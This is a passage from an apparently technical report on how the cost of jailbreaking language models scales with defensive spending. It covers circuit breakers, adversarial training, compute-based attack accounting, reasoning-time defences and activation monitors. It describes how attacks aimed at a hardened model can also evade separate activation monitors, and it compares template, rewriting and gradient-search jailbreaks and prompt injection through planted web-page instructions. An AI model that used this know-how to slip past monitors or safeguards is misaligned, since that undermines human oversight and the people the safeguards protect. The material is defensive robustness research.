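Attacks on a hardened model's own resistance can also fool separate monitors. This happened with the two models mentioned in the discussion of ensembles, which are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Bailey and colleagues studied. One was hardened by latent adversarial training and the other by circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations when it handles harmful content, so that it can't write a coherent answer.

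The researchers trained new monitors on each hardened model, then ran attacks designed only to overcome the model's resistance, not to fool the monitors. The attack on the circuit-breaker model succeeded on 95% of requests, and many of the monitors missed it, some with a recall of zero. On the original model, monitors of the same kinds generally caught attacks that were not designed to evade them.

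Bailey and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers contain an implicit harm detector, because the model has to detect harmful content before it can scramble its activations. An attack that evades this detector may also evade a separate monitor that reads the same activations. In that case, the attacker needs only one search to get past both defences.

Hardening a model could add little protection if the attacks that beat it also tend to evade the monitor. Suppose hardening stops 90% of attacks, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks on the original model. If the two worked independently, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But if the monitor caught only 10% of the attacks that beat the hardened model, 9% would get past both, compared with 10% for the monitor alone on the original model.

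The effect varied between monitors. On the circuit-breaker model, probes that read the answer still caught the attack, although their scores moved much closer to those for harmless text. An out-of-distribution detector that read the request worked better than it had on the original model, probably because the training had made harmful activations more unusual. An attack that also targeted the monitors could evade all of them, and it still drew harmful answers to more than 75% of requests on the circuit-breaker model and more than 60% on the other.

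An operator should therefore measure a monitor's recall on attacks that beat the hardened model. Recall measured on the original model could greatly overstate the combined protection from the hardening and the monitor.

OAT should avoid this problem for the monitor used in training, since it trains the model to preserve the signal that monitor relies on. OAT's effect on the accuracy of other monitors on the same model is unknown.

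Activation consistency training might even help some monitors. It makes the model's activations on a disguised request resemble those on the plain one at the last tokens before the answer, where many request monitors are applied. If a probe built for the original model flags the plain request, it should be more likely to flag the disguised one too. Shah and colleagues did not test any monitors, but running existing probes on their hardened models would be an easy way to check.

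## How the balance changes as both sides spend more

In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, the attacker needed 64 times as much search against a model hardened with OAT as against one with no hardening. That result covers only one amount of hardening. A company deciding whether to harden its model further needs to know how much the attacker's costs would rise if the company spent twice or ten times as much on hardening.

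### The slope

Suppose the cost of a successful attack, A, depends on the compute the defender has spent, D, in this way:

A = k × Dˢ

The constant k sets the level of attack costs, and s sets how fast they rise as defence compute increases. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relation is a straight line with slope s. If s is 1, doubling the defence compute doubles the attacker's cost. If s is below 1, the attacker's cost grows more slowly than the defender's.

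With a slope of 0.5, doubling the defence compute raises the attack cost by about 41% (a factor of 2^0.5). To double the attack cost, the defender has to use four times as much compute.

| Slope s | Rise in attack cost when defence compute doubles | Defence compute needed to double attack cost | Defence compute needed to raise attack cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 16 times | 10,000 times |
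| 0.5 | 41% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 68% | 2.5 times | 22 times |
| 1 | 100% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1.25 | 138% | 1.7 times | 6.3 times |

A slope below 1 favours the attacker, but further hardening can still be worthwhile because the slope compares percentage changes, not dollar amounts. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and a company that has spent $50 on hardening considers spending another $50. The extra spending would add $414 to the cost of each attack if an attack currently costs $1,000, but only about two cents if it currently costs five cents.

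### How Howe and colleagues measured it

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, estimated this slope for two families of openly released models. The ten Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ in little except size. The Qwen2.5 models are newer and better, and the ones tested range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

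They turned most of the models into classifiers by replacing the last layer with one that chooses between two labels. The six classification tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless of two, and two simple comparisons, one of passwords and one of word lengths. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests. Success is easy to define for classifiers, because an attack works if the model labelled the text correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

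The defence was adversarial training. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. The attacks became stronger each round. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, although a model trained for one task has fewer abilities to lose than a chatbot.

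The researchers found the slope by saving the model after each round and estimating how much compute per input an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of inputs. With that much compute, an attacker who can use any of many messages will get about one in 50 through, while one who needs a particular message to get through has a 2% chance.

The slopes were below 1 at every model size studied, and lower still against kinds of attack that the training had not covered. The researchers present the slopes as lines on graphs, so the 0.5 used in this section is an illustration, not an estimate.

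An earlier version of the study, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), found rough parity in some settings and an advantage for attackers in others. In a talk that October, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, gave a more optimistic estimate than the later results. He said a developer only had to double its spending on adversarial training to make an attacker spend twice as much. The earlier paper's main graph used film reviews and a 5% success target, while the later paper's used spam and 2%. An operator should therefore not treat a slope from one task and one kind of attack as a constant.

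### The gap in absolute cost

The slope does not measure the initial gap between the attacker's and defender's compute. Both versions of the study measure compute as a share of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of pretraining compute succeeded half the time against Pythia models without adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

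Pretraining a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. On the hypothetical $3-an-hour chip from earlier, that attack takes a minute and costs five cents. The defender's training takes ten minutes and costs 50 cents, ten times as much as one attack. It cuts the attacker's success rate at least fivefold, and the protection applies to every attack of that kind.

Further training has less effect on the cost of an attack. Suppose the slope is 0.5 from this point on, and that when the defender spends 50 cents, an attack with some fixed chance of success costs five cents. If the defender spends $50 instead, the cost of that attack rises to 50 cents. The defender now spends 100 times as much as a single attacker, up from ten times. Whenever the slope is below 1, this ratio grows as defence spending increases.

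According to the earlier paper, an attack takes orders of magnitude less compute than adversarial training. Gleave made the same point in his talk, but added that the leading developers have far more compute than a non-profit like his, and called adversarial training "low hanging fruit" for them. Increasing the compute an attacker needs also took much less compute with adversarial training than with a larger model.

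### Why defence might win at larger scale

Howe and colleagues argue that the slope for any one model matters less in the long run than how the lines shift as models grow. The lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so adversarial training with the same share of pretraining compute forced attackers to use more compute. If the shift continues, a single attack on a large enough model will eventually take more compute than the adversarial training.

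Larger models needed fewer rounds of training than smaller ones to become equally hard to attack, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall. When the form of the attack changed slightly, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably kept its protection when the attack changed more.

The forecast extends a trend from models of at most a few billion parameters to much larger ones. It assumes that developers will keep devoting a similar share of pretraining compute to hardening, so the absolute amount will grow, and that neither side will find a much better method. However, the researchers note that changing a model's activations directly, as in latent adversarial training, finds training examples with less compute than their method did, and could change the slope in the defender's favour.

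The attacker's budget is another assumption. Gleave pointed out that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets, so attackers may be willing to spend the extra resources required.

Image classifiers offer a longer record. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that accuracy under attack on a standard test rose from 44% to 71% in six years. The best results often came from very large models that industrial laboratories had trained with large budgets. So compute helped, but even the best classifiers still misclassified more than a quarter of the attacked images.

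### Counting operations instead of queries

Most tests of language models report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries, which treats every query as if it took the same amount of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up all the operations an attack uses, including those of the model under attack, any second model that helps the attacker, and the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. It uses the rule of thumb from the section on running costs, and adds twice that count when an attack also has to work backwards through the model.

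They draw a risk-compute curve from these totals. For each number of steps the attacker may take, the curve shows the average number of operations used per request and the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far. Suppose an attacker tries 100 requests and each query takes 4 trillion operations. The attack succeeds on 30 requests with the first query and on another 20 with the second. The first point on the curve is 4 trillion operations and 30%. The attacker stops working on a request once the attack succeeds, so only 70 requests need the second query. That query raises the average to 6.8 trillion operations and the success rate to 50%.

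The researchers summarise each curve by the compute at which the success rate first reaches 50%. The table gives this figure, in trillions of operations, and the success rates within ten steps for three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model.

| Type of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Success within ten steps, 0.5 billion | Success within ten steps, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
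| Search using the model's internals | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by a second language model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The search and the templates have similar rates of success against the largest model within ten steps. But each step of the search takes far more compute, and the templates were about 18 times as efficient by the researchers' measure of risk gained per operation. A defence that stopped only the search would leave the attacker with a method that takes less compute and works more often.

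Between the smallest and the largest model, the compute needed rose 20-fold for the search attack and 2.8-fold for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little. But much of this difference comes from the compute needed to run the models. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step of the search takes roughly 15 times as much compute. Any greater resistance therefore accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. In the template attack, the judge is the same size whichever model is under attack, which limits the increase in compute.

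The totals for the attacks that need little compute also look too low. By the paper's formula and average text lengths, the judge uses at least 29 trillion operations to read a single answer, but the paper reports a total of only 8.2 trillion for templates against the smallest model. The comparison between types of attack is probably sound, since the search takes so much more compute, but the exact ratios are doubtful.

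Even the largest amount of computation in the table, 399.7 trillion operations per request, costs little. At a 50% success rate, each success takes about 800 trillion operations, or four seconds on the hypothetical chip, and costs a third of a cent.

The curves can also show where further spending stops helping. When the researchers prepared an attack on a small open model and used it on a larger one, its success rate levelled off at about 15%. A defender could not tell from a single success rate whether the attacker had run out of budget or reached a limit.

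The method has limits. The operation count excludes human labour, and the measure of success does not account for how useful the answer is. The experiments stopped at ten steps, used an automated judge, and included no attacks designed to beat a particular defence.

### When more training makes attacks cheaper

The formula with the slope assumes that the compute needed for an attack rises smoothly with defence spending, but some kinds of training reduce it even as they add to the developer's spending. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The first stage after pretraining, which uses examples to teach the model to follow instructions, raised the compute for a template attack from 9.2 to 52.4 trillion operations. Training on preferences between answers then reduced it to 40.9 trillion,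 and training on tasks with checkable results reduced it to 25.7 trillion, about half its peak.

Safety training can also have mixed effects. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained for safety with reinforcement learning. Against the safety-trained version, the template attack needed 16% more compute and the rewriting attack needed 43% more. But the search using the model's internals reached 50% success against this version at 189 trillion operations, while it never reached 50% against the original within ten steps. The researchers suggest this is because the safety training used ordinary language, whereas the search finds unusual strings of tokens.

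In the safer version, the compute needed for a template attack also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least. A company that measures only the average may overestimate its protection against the misuse it worries about most.

### Spending more compute on each answer

Adversarial training takes extra compute once per model. A defender can also let the model reason for longer before answering, which takes extra compute on every request. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied both the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attack or the number of attempts.

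Many of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage of misleading text written by an attacker. In another, it had to use a web page that contained planted instructions to answer a question. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. In some, it rose at first, perhaps because the model needs a minimum amount of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

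The models had no adversarial training for these tasks and no information about the attacks. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, so this defence does not reduce capability the way hardening does.

More reasoning worked less well against requests for harmful information. It did not reliably stop attackers, who often worded requests so that the rules did not clearly forbid an answer. Zaremba and colleagues explain that extra compute helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case. It doesn't help if the rule is ambiguous, if the model doesn't know the rule, or if it can't tell instructions from other text.

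For this report's example 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning take 16 trillion operations. At ten million requests a day, that is about 222 chip-hours, or $667 a day. The true cost would be higher, because chips run less efficiently when generating text one token at a time. If one request in a million is an attack, the company pays about $67 in extra reasoning per attack. Staging, which uses the longer reasoning only for the most suspicious 5% of requests, would cut the daily cost to $33.

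The OpenAI experiments don't yield a slope comparable with the one for adversarial training, because the researchers measured the attacker's resources in tokens, attempts or search steps, depending on the test. They would first have to convert all of these to operations.

The later paper *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer, but only if the attacker can't see the reasoning. If the attacker can see it, longer reasoning consistently makes the model less robust. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract it, and models that use tools while they reason remain vulnerable.

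*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already robust. It proposes that reasoning helps a model follow its safety instructions only if the attacked input is close enough to what the model saw in training. Adversarial training brings more attacks within that range. If this is right, spending on adversarial training and spending on reasoning support each other, and a company that pays for longer reasoning on an unhardened model may gain little robustness.

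Gleave has become more hopeful about defence since his 2024 talk. The introduction to his 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution attributes this partly to reasoning models and to methods for monitoring their internal states. It also says that FAR.AI's automated attacks could still find jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok that work across whole subject areas, for a few hundred dollars in usage fees.

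### The missing curve for activation monitors

None of these studies measured how the cost of evading an activation monitor grows with the defender's spending. Howe and colleagues hardened text classifiers, and the other experiments tested how well language models without a monitor resisted attacks.

The classifiers are the closest match because each consists of a language model and a small final layer that turns activations into a label, much as a probe does. Adversarial training changes the language model, as OAT does, although OAT keeps the probe fixed. It is reasonable to expect OAT to follow a similar pattern, with large gains from the first small investment and smaller gains later.

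An attacker only has to change the label to beat a spam filter, but to benefit from evading an activation monitor, they also need the model to produce a useful answer. This requirement should raise attack costs. It might also make the slope steeper if hardening forces the attacker to accept worse and worse answers, but nobody has measured whether it does.

The benefit of model size may not carry over either. In the 2026 case study of OAT-style training, the probes on the larger model withstood longer searches than those on the smaller one. This fits the trend Howe and colleagues found, but the case study tested only one model of each size, so the difference could be due to chance.

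Retraining a monitor probably has its own curve. The defender's axis should show money, because most of the upkeep cost is paying people to check examples. A graph of compute alone would understate the cost, since fitting a new probe takes almost no compute compared with hardening a model. The 70 rounds of retraining described earlier suggest a slope close to zero over that range, because the attacker kept finding evasions. To confirm this, a study would have to record the smallest search that evaded the monitor in each round.

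For any of these defences, the missing curve would plot the cheapest attack that gets a fixed share of useful answers past the monitor against the defender's total spending. Given two levels of spending, D₁ and D₂, and the matching attack costs, A₁ and A₂, the slope between them is

s = log(A₂ / A₁) / log(D₂ / D₁)

The formula can't use the 64-fold increase from OAT because the defender used no compute on hardening before OAT, so it would have to divide by zero. But a researcher could save the model at several points during one OAT run and attack each version. If the attacker needed 4,096 steps against the model after 512 updates and 8,192 steps after 2,048 updates, the defender's compute would have risen fourfold and the attacker's twofold, for a slope of 0.5.

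The researcher would have to keep the monitor's false positive rate the same at every point and test the model's ordinary abilities each time. Without those tests, a steep slope might only mean that the model had become worse at everything, including harmful tasks.

Such an experiment would be affordable. The longest search in the original OAT study took about ten hours on one GPU. Running three searches of that length against each of five saved versions would take 150 hours and cost $450 at $3 an hour, plus roughly $124 for the training run. Searches ten times as long would cost $4,500.
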